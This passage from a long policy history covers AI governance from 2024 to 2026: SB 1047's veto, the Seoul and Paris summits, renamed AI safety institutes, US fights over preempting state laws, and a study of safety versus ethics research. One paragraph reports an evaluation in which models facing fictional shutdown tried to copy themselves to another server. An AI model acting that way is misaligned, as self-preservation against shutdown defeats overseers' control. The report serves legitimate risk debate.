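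In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not mention open models. His concern with how people use AI resembled that of AI-ethics critics, and his concern for innovation resembled the industry's. Because the message was a public justification, it cannot show how much the lobbying mattered.

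Newsom's point that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is in tension with his worry about innovation, because it supports a law that covers more developers, including many who publish their weights. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the frontier-safety blogger thezvi also objected that rules about use are hard to enforce once an unsafe system is available. Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

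### Shared positions and shared reasons

| Position | Who held it | Reason they shared | Where their reasons differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the Mozilla statement | AI-ethics critics, LeCun, Ng, Mistral, an investor from Andreessen's firm | Closed control would give a few companies too much power | Some wanted to hold companies to account, others to build and sell models freely |
| For binding EU rules on foundation models | Future of Life Institute, Corporate Europe Observatory | Developers should not police themselves | Severe risks; rights, copyright and the environment |
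| Against SB 1047 | Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, California Chamber of Commerce | Developers cannot control what others do with a published model | Protecting open research; protecting business |
| For SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety's political arm, unions, National Organization for Women | Companies should answer for the harm they cause | Preventing catastrophe; protecting vulnerable people |

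Mozilla and the Chamber of Commerce had the most similar reasons, making nearly the same argument about liability. The Mozilla statement brought together people who disagreed more. Kak and Mensch agreed that a few companies should not control AI, but Kak wanted governments to require developers to prove their systems safe before release, while Mensch wanted governments not to regulate his models.

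## Governments take up the criticism, Seoul to Paris

While legislators in Brussels and Sacramento argued over open weights, the hosts of the next two summits broadened the agenda beyond safety. In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity. For Paris, France dropped "safety" from the summit's title and made it part of one of five themes. French officials defended these choices with arguments that critics of Bletchley had been making since 2023.

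### Seoul widens the theme

The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 offered something to most of those critics. Daniel Castro had wanted the next hosts to discuss adoption, and unions and campaign groups had complained of exclusion. The governments called safety, innovation and inclusivity inter-related, which let them avoid ranking the three.

The practical work still followed the Bletchley agenda. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to identify, assess and manage severe risks from their models. They included OpenAI, Google, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Meta, the best-known publisher of open models. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company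 will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Yoshua Bengio's group presented an interim version of its scientific report.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, complained that Seoul had emphasised safety and almost nothing else. MacCarthy ignores the declaration's wording but describes the commitments fairly well. Frontier-safety advocates expected Paris to build on those commitments.

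### How France planned its summit

President Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the Paris summit in March 2024, according to *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), a guide from the French United Nations association (AFNU). Bouverot, who has a doctorate in AI, had just co-chaired a commission on France's AI strategy. In a note dated 26 November 2024, France told EU governments that working groups had been working on the five themes since June, so officials had probably settled the themes by mid-year.

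The new name dates from about the same time. On 18 July, the French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), an order appointing a budget adviser, still called the event the summit on AI "sécurité", a French word for both safety and security. The next day, Bouverot explained the name "AI Action Summit" on an American podcast. France chose the themes and the name before Donald Trump won the US election that November and before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its rivals in January 2025, so neither event can explain those choices.

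Bouverot told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the word "safety" tends to focus attention on risks and keeps people from being "on the front foot". She wanted the conversation to include more than "the happy few", and thought talk of frontier models meant little to citizens around the world, who would care more about detecting cancer or improving schools. The organisers of the 2023 protest letter had also objected to a small, closed meeting about remote dangers. But they wanted to discuss people harmed by algorithms, while most of Bouverot's examples were benefits.

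Bouverot said little about bias. When the host asked how much she worried about it, she replied that bias also exists in the real world, then turned to the shortage of women in AI and her hope for gender-balanced photographs of the summit. She said more about work. She expected most jobs to change rather than disappear, and thought employers should discuss the changes with unions, as they often do in Germany.

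She also ruled out further voluntary commitments. The Paris summit would review the existing ones, and she wanted technical standards and published results so that outsiders would not have to rely on companies' word. Amba Kak had also objected at Bletchley to relying on companies' promises, though she wanted laws to replace them.

Safety kept at most a fifth of the formal programme. It fell under the theme of trust, which also covered disinformation, ethics and discrimination. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists cybersecurity and malicious use among the risks for this theme, but not loss of control. In the November note, France named three priorities for the whole summit, none of which was safety: open and inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and global governance.

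Parts of the press kit resembled AI-ethics criticism. French officials objected to "excessive concentration" of the AI market among a few private companies and called the industry's energy use "untenable". They also had commercial reasons to say so. France's leading AI company is much smaller than its American rivals, so the country gains from an attack on concentration, and the same press kit advertised France's nuclear electricity to companies that build data centres. By the end of the summit, France had announced more than €109 billion in planned investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

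Bouverot did not credit particular critics. In an interview shortly before the summit, she said France had not caused the change in the global conversation about AI but was happy with it. Her remark is some evidence that the criticism had made her task easier, but it does not show that France would otherwise have held another summit like Bletchley.

### "Science fiction"

Bouverot made her best-known remark about the summit in several versions. In the interview, she called the period around Bletchley, when ChatGPT was still new, "a bit of a science fiction moment", and said there was no evidence "today" of a risk that AI could escape human control. When she wrote about giving everyone access to AI in her introduction to the press kit, she said she wanted to demystify the technology "in a shift from science fiction to reality". At the opening ceremony on 10 February, she said it was "high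 time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI applications, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025).

Her critics treated these statements as one. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that she had dismissed existential risk as science fiction. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, placed the dismissal in the opening address. The sentence from the ceremony does not mention extinction or loss of control, and could by itself be a call for practical uses. Given the interview, however, the critics' reading is probably right. According to Campos and Touzet, banners in the main hall also promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

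Bouverot's claim about the evidence was open to challenge. In December 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that some leading models tried to copy themselves to a new server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown. The attempts failed, and a staged test does not show that a model could escape from a real company, but the result is still evidence about the risk. Bengio thought that nobody could still dismiss loss of control as science fiction, although experts disagreed widely about its likelihood.

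### Safety in the side rooms

Bouverot had said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Bengio's group had published the first full International AI Safety Report at the end of January, with more than a hundred contributors. But the organisers gave it little prominence. Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that they had pushed it into one of many side events, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a RUSI commentary that it was discussed in "a back room".

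The companies' safety frameworks also received little attention at the Paris summit. Campos and Touzet found no follow-up to the Seoul promises in the official programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described participants hastily arranging presentations in hotels around Paris. CSIS reported that many of the companies had kept their promise to write a framework, but none presented one at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

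Wildeford, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Campos and Touzet all wanted more attention to severe risks, so they were likely to notice its absence. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, a friendlier account, supports their main point. It describes Bengio's report as out of step with a summit that "looked to tools not rules", and notes that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain had joked that Bengio's report was too long to read.

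French officials made their case for tools in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They argued that Bletchley had started to build a scientific consensus, and that the next step was to develop open technical solutions and common standards with high levels of safety. They also arranged a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would practise responding to cyberattacks. But the programme didn't include a comparison of the companies' frameworks, which would have been an obvious way to begin on common standards.

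### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the new US vice president, addressed the leaders on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the subject of the conference "a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he then made several arguments that outsiders had been making since 2023.

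Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He said that power plants and chip factories would win the future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised this as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without prior approval. Marc Andreessen had made the same argument, including the attack on precaution, in his 2023 manifesto. He had also tried to explain why AI would not want to kill anyone. Vance offered no such explanation, so he rejected Bletchley's priorities without answering the case for them.

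Vance's second argument concerned companies' motives. He said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively often have an established advantage, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Andreessen, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made much the same argument in 2023. AI-ethics critics had also warned of regulatory capture, but they wanted stricter laws that companies did not write.

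Asking who benefits is sound advice, but the answer is not always the one Vance expected. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's SB 1047, even though it covered only the most expensive models. His description of incumbents fits Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony better than the industry's conduct in 2024.

Vance also promised that American AI would be free from "ideological bias" and would never restrict free speech. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and First World War soldiers as women. AI-ethics critics also objected to bias, but they meant systems that treat people unfairly because of race or sex, while Vance used the word for companies' attempts to make their systems more diverse. His fear that massive companies would use AI to control what people think was closer to LeCun's warning about a few firms controlling everyone's "digital diet".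 Vance did not take up LeCun's remedy of open models.

Vance said that AI would make people more productive and never replace them, and he expected higher wages to follow. He guaranteed American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. British unions had asked Rishi Sunak for an equal seat in almost the same words, because they expected employers to use algorithms against workers. Vance announced no protection against that. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that labour leaders at the summit were still worried about AI's effect on workers.

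Vance's speech covered three of the AI-ethics critics' main subjects (concentrated power, bias and work), but he mainly argued for less regulation. He may not have taken these subjects from the critics, since American conservatives had their own quarrels with large technology companies. A government could agree with AI-ethics critics that all three mattered more than extinction and still do the opposite of what those critics wanted.

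### What the Paris statement left out

Participating governments issued a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The table compares its text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, with the Bletchley Declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from misuse and problems of control | Names none; praises the earlier summits' work on safety and promises to address risks to reliable information |
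| Inclusion | Cooperation should help developing countries build AI capacity | The first priority, with a new platform to support AI in the public interest |
| Sustainability | AI could help with climate and clean energy | AI must itself become sustainable; the governments welcome an observatory on its energy use |
| Openness | No mention of open models | Solutions should focus on open models, within each country's rules |
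| Power of large companies | Nothing | Governments should avoid market concentration |
| Bias and privacy | Critically important | Neither named, though human rights and gender equality are |

The Paris statement includes two subjects that AI-ethics critics had failed to get into the Bletchley Declaration. Kak had asked for action on concentrated power, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had long warned about the environmental impact of large models. The statement also explicitly endorses openness, as its advocates had wanted. Yet it is weaker than its predecessor on discrimination, which had been central to the complaint about Bletchley.

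The governments planned modest action. They backed the energy observatory, the public-interest platform and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They mentioned the voluntary safety commitments from the earlier summits but did not add to them or say how anyone would check compliance.

### Who refused to sign, and why

The Canadian government lists 60 signatories: the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 states, including China and India. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, gives the same total, while CSIS counts 61. The United States and Britain did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list, though this does not prove that they refused to sign.

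A government spokesperson explained Britain's decision to the Financial Times, saying the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Campos and Touzet took this as a sign that Britain might defend the Bletchley agenda. That reason fits their reading, but it also fits a government that cared about security and had little interest in extinction risk. Days later, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of their AI institute.

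American motives are less certain because the accounts rest on unnamed sources or guesswork. CSIS reported that the United States disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the claim that the United States objected to the mention of diversity as widespread speculation. He also cited a report in the Times that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

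If the Times was right, the Americans got only one of the three. The Paris statement does not mention existential risk, but it refers repeatedly to the environment and the United Nations. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the text by 7 February, four days before Vance spoke. Transformer found the final version identical to a draft it had leaked the week before. Vance's speech therefore did not change the wording. French officials had been shifting their attention away from severe risks since the previous summer and may not have needed American pressure to omit them.

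Britain and the United States seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more detail on governance and security, and the Trump administration apparently wanted fewer international commitments.

### Failure or correction

Frontier-safety advocates considered Paris a failure. Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the summit as a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions and campaigners had used about Bletchley. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* also criticised the treatment of safety as an afterthought while AI was advancing quickly. Some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

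MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted. He argued that politicians in 2023 had been embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. They had therefore adopted the term "AI safety", which was vague enough to cover those fears and more ordinary dangers. He thought governments could use the Paris summit to drop the fears of extinction and concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

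These are mostly the misuse risks that the UK government had put on the Bletchley programme. The Paris statement mentions disinformation only indirectly and doesn't mention the others. MacCarthy also praised government testing of new models before release, which was part of the Bletchley agenda, so he was defending much of what frontier-safety advocates accused Paris of neglecting. He thought it would be unfortunate if governments gave algorithmic bias a lower priority along with extinction risk.

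France had a stronger case for changing who took part. By the count in its press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. The Paris summit brought in people from more than 100 countries, and over 700 participants had worked on its five themes. But as CSIS observed, so large a group found it much harder to agree. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that severe risks needed a separate, narrower forum, and that trying to restore them to a broad summit would produce weak results on every subject. UK officials had defended Bletchley's narrow scope in much the same way.

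AI-ethics critics had reasons to welcome the change of subject. Before the summit, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, complained that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact at the open-model company Hugging Face, hoped a planned coalition on sustainable AI would persuade companies to publish more about their energy use.

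After the Paris summit, Computer Weekly reported that some civil society groups feared politicians and companies were putting speed and innovation ahead of safety and regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not want extinction risk forgotten, noted that discussion of current harms was muted as well. By the standards of the 2023 protest letter, Paris was an improvement, because it consulted far more of the people Bletchley had left out. But the Paris statement commits its signatories to none of the legal measures, such as liability for harm, that Kak and the other civil society participants had asked for at Bletchley.

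## The split between AI-ethics critics and accelerationists in 2025

For two years, AI-ethics critics had argued that governments worried too much about extinction and too little about discrimination. In 2025, the British and American governments played down both concerns. Accelerationists, who by then had allies in the White House, wanted fewer rules of any kind, including the ones AI-ethics critics had spent years asking for. The two groups now fought over what governments should do instead of focusing on extinction.

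### The renamed institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

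Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a letter to the chair of a select committee, published by UK Parliament (2025), he said the new name met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". In a written statement, also published by UK Parliament, he said the name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding plan, which promised early tests for discrimination. But if the staff had done little of this testing by 2025, Kyle was dropping a commitment more than ending existing work.

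The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected mainly to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because frontier models themselves have security weaknesses. MacCarthy, who had welcomed the decline of extinction talk in Paris, thought every testing institute should assess bias because he expected developers, not their business customers, to address it.

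The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave new instructions to scientists who worked with the American AI Safety Institute. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' output.

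Genevieve Smith, who runs a responsible-AI programme at Berkeley, replied that researchers can measure bias. She and her colleagues had given ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Compared with its answers to standard American and British English, its answers to the other varieties showed 9 per cent less comprehension and 25 per cent more demeaning content. In another study, women appeared in 16 per cent of AI-generated pictures of financial analysts, though they hold about 44 per cent of those jobs in the United States. The ChatGPT result is the stronger reply to the charge of ideology, because people can reasonably disagree about whether pictures should match the workforce, but a chatbot that understands some customers less well is a worse product whatever one thinks about diversity.

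Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

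Neither the British nor the American announcement mentions loss of control, but both governments kept testing for misuse, which had been half of the Bletchley programme. Neither announcement left a place for work on fairness. On paper, frontier-safety advocates therefore lost less than AI-ethics critics, but in practice CAISI struggled. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August 2026 that it still had no permanent leader, after Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job in April four days after starting. NIST also renamed the consortium of companies and universities attached to the old institute and refocused it on innovation and adoption. FedScoop reported that the consortium had about 280 members and that it was unclear what the group had done since 2024.

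### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump used the word "existential" against AI-ethics critics in an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". Kamala Harris had earlier broadened the term to include the harm biased algorithms do to people, whereas Trump applied it to some of the efforts to correct that bias.

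Trump's definition of DEI in AI includes concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which are common terms in research on algorithmic fairness. It also includes discrimination by race or sex, which AI-ethics critics also oppose. His main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings, the same kind of failure JD Vance had mocked in Paris.

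Federal agencies may now buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. Officials may exempt national security systems. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the rules, the company pays to remove the model.

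The order covers only government purchases, and Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant" to regulate what private models do. The disclosure option also makes the order milder than its title suggests. It could still have a wide influence, because companies are unlikely to train a separate model for the government. In its AI plan, released the same day, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* called this "top-down censorship".

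The distraction argument predicts that present harms will get more attention when extinction risk gets less. The year 2025 was a rough test of this prediction. In Washington, attention moved to economic growth, competition with China and national security, and discrimination got less than before. The test is only rough because the same election removed the supporters of both causes, but it still counts against the assumption that attention would shift from extinction risk to fairness.

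### A ten-year ban on state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so most American AI rules came from the states. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Futurism. Automated decision systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses loans. The ban would have blocked laws against discrimination as well as laws on catastrophic risk, such as the successor to SB 1047 that Scott Wiener was preparing in California.

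Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down, and would be hardest on startups that cannot pay lawyers in every state. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, Trump's technology advisers, backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Complying with many different laws does cost companies money, but the House proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the moratorium would have left almost no rules rather than a single national standard.

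Opponents organised several overlapping campaigns. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* describes a letter from more than 140 organisations, including the Alphabet Workers Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). The signatories warned of discrimination and, in the same sentence, of "the unpredictable safety risks posed by this nascent industry". Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 civil rights groups, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, wrote separately to senators.

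Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, worked with organisations that protect children online. Common Sense Media (2025) counted 77 groups in this coalition in May, and Encode AI (2025) counted more than 140 by 28 June. They wrote that the ban would give companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control".

State officials from both parties also objected. Forty attorneys general called the ban "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, according to Morrison Foerster's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10 Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Legislators from all 50 states signed a letter whose lead signatories were a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* shows that Encode and Common Sense helped organise the letter. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed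 the ban.

In the Senate, a budget bill may not contain provisions that are mainly about other policy. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains. The condition applied to $500 million in new grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting children's safety and consumer privacy. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with some exemptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the amendment that removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

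The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. All 100 senators voted and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted against the measure he had been promoting. Many Republicans probably voted against it because they expected it to fail, not because they objected in principle to overriding state laws. Even Cantwell looked forward to "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

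Neither AI-ethics critics nor frontier-safety advocates can claim most of the credit. The Republicans who mattered talked about children, consumers and states' rights, and very little in the record suggests that concerns about discrimination or extinction influenced them.

### The People's AI Action Plan and *The AI Con*

AI-ethics critics then tried to offer their own agenda. In the week of the order against "woke AI", more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups, including the AI Now Institute, answered the White House plan with a short statement called the People's AI Action Plan. They objected that lobbyists for technology and oil companies were writing the rules, and wanted the government to put workers, families and the environment first. They did not mention extinction. The statement set out priorities rather than draft laws, which helped attract signatories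 but gave legislators little to vote on.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at Timnit Gebru's institute, had supplied an argument for this kind of opposition in *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. They argue that boosters, who promise that AI will bring abundance, and doomers, who fear that it will kill everyone, both believe that companies are building something like a mind, that it will soon exceed human abilities, and that its arrival is more or less inevitable. The two groups differ over whether the result will be good. In Bender and Hanna's view, both positions make the product seem enormously powerful, which benefits the companies that sell it, and make the people it already harms seem unimportant.

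Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated technologies. They want people to ask what task a company is automating, who benefits, and how the system has been tested. They also recommend that people ridicule and refuse these products, and that workers bargain over them, as Hollywood's writers did during their 2023 strike.

The conclusion resembles the TESCREAL thesis, but it depends on shared assumptions about technology rather than a shared history, so a reader can accept it without any view on eugenics. The conclusion also allowed AI-ethics critics to fight accelerationists without joining the frontier-safety camp. If fear of superintelligence helps sell AI, an alliance with people who express that fear would strengthen the companies selling it.

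The argument is weakest on inevitability, because people who ask governments to stop the training of larger models believe that superintelligence can still be prevented. Boosters and doomers also wanted opposite things from Congress in June 2025, when Encode was lobbying against a ban that Sacks supported. AI systems have become much more capable since the book appeared, which weakens its claim that their powers are mostly hype. The book's questions about who benefits do not depend on that claim, and they become more pressing if the systems can replace skilled workers.

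### The December order and Colorado

Republicans tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through a defence spending bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* lists Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the groups that wrote to oppose this. Mozilla had opposed SB 1047, which SAG-AFTRA supported, but it still wanted states to be able to pass laws.

After the attempt failed, Trump signed the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can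 Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

The test case was Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad state law requiring companies to assess and manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Government lawyers argued that a company can prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, and that a law forcing it to do so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This was the first time the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down.

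No court ruled on the argument, because Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the law on 14 May. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps decide on a job, loan or medical treatment, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". EPIC complained that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Industry had been pressing Colorado to change the original law since it passed, so the lawsuit may only have sped up its replacement.

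The Federal Trade Commission proposed another way to challenge state AI laws on 1 July 2026. It warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state laws might be deceiving their customers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Its main example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

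Private companies have also challenged less controversial laws. In July 2026, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and that xAI appealed.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their June draft, which a safety group thought did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. In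 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

| Federal measure | Effect on state laws against discrimination | Effect on state laws on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, defeated in July 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | No enforcement for ten years |
| December 2025 order | Lawsuits and loss of grants; the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado | Also at risk of lawsuits and loss of grants |
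| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | Federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict | Not its main subject |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly untouched if they apply to businesses that use AI | No new duties in the three areas, unless Congress accepts Trahan's change |

The groups that were allied in 2025 now have different laws to defend. A frontier-safety group might accept the FRONTIER Act in exchange for national audits, while a civil rights group would gain little from those audits and would have to trust judges not to interpret "developer" to include employers and banks. Neither has had to choose yet. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had passed committee by 17 September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January.

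### How little the researchers work together

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap*, published in December 2025. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 editions of twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

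Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 (9.5 per cent) that were mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

By Roytburg and Miller's count, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also counted the hops between authors. Each hop is one co-authorship, so two people who have both written with a third are two hops apart. Within five hops, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not enormous.

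Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, since prolific authors connect many others, rather than from a quarrel between the two fields.

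They also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both lists, which casts doubt on the idea of two closed camps. Some may only have mentioned fairness in a paper about security, but others had presumably worked on both subjects.

The categories are also broader than the sides in the public dispute. "Safety" includes people who study reliability or ways around a chatbot's safeguards, and *Whose Safety?* found that few safety papers deal with catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument keeps the fields apart, as does the charge that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use, but they did not test either explanation. Separate training, conferences and funders could produce the same network without any hostility between the fields.

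### Cooperation and its limits

The campaigns over state laws are the best evidence of cooperation in 2025. Some frontier-safety advocates, unions and civil rights groups signed the same letters, and Encode shared the work of organising with child-safety groups. Arvind Narayanan had found the two camps generally unwilling to work together, but in these campaigns some of them did.

Child-safety groups seem to have made the cooperation easier. Encode led its coalition with them, while the largest civil rights groups wrote a separate letter. Groups could campaign about children without settling whether extinction was plausible, and the campaign appealed to Republicans such as Blackburn.

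The coalition was also defensive. Its members agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but not on how they should do it. No comparable coalition formed in 2025 around a bill that combined tests for catastrophic risk with protection against discrimination. Bender and Hanna continued to treat doomers as part of the effort to sell AI, and Gebru did not abandon her argument that existential risk is a distraction. Both camps had more reason to cooperate when accelerationists tried to remove all state AI laws at once than when they attacked only Colorado's.

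## The New Delhi summit and the extinction alarm of 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, while Congress argued over state laws. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the global South. Seven months later, a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought the risk of extinction back into American politics, and critics replied with many of the arguments they had used in 2023.

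### The New Delhi declaration

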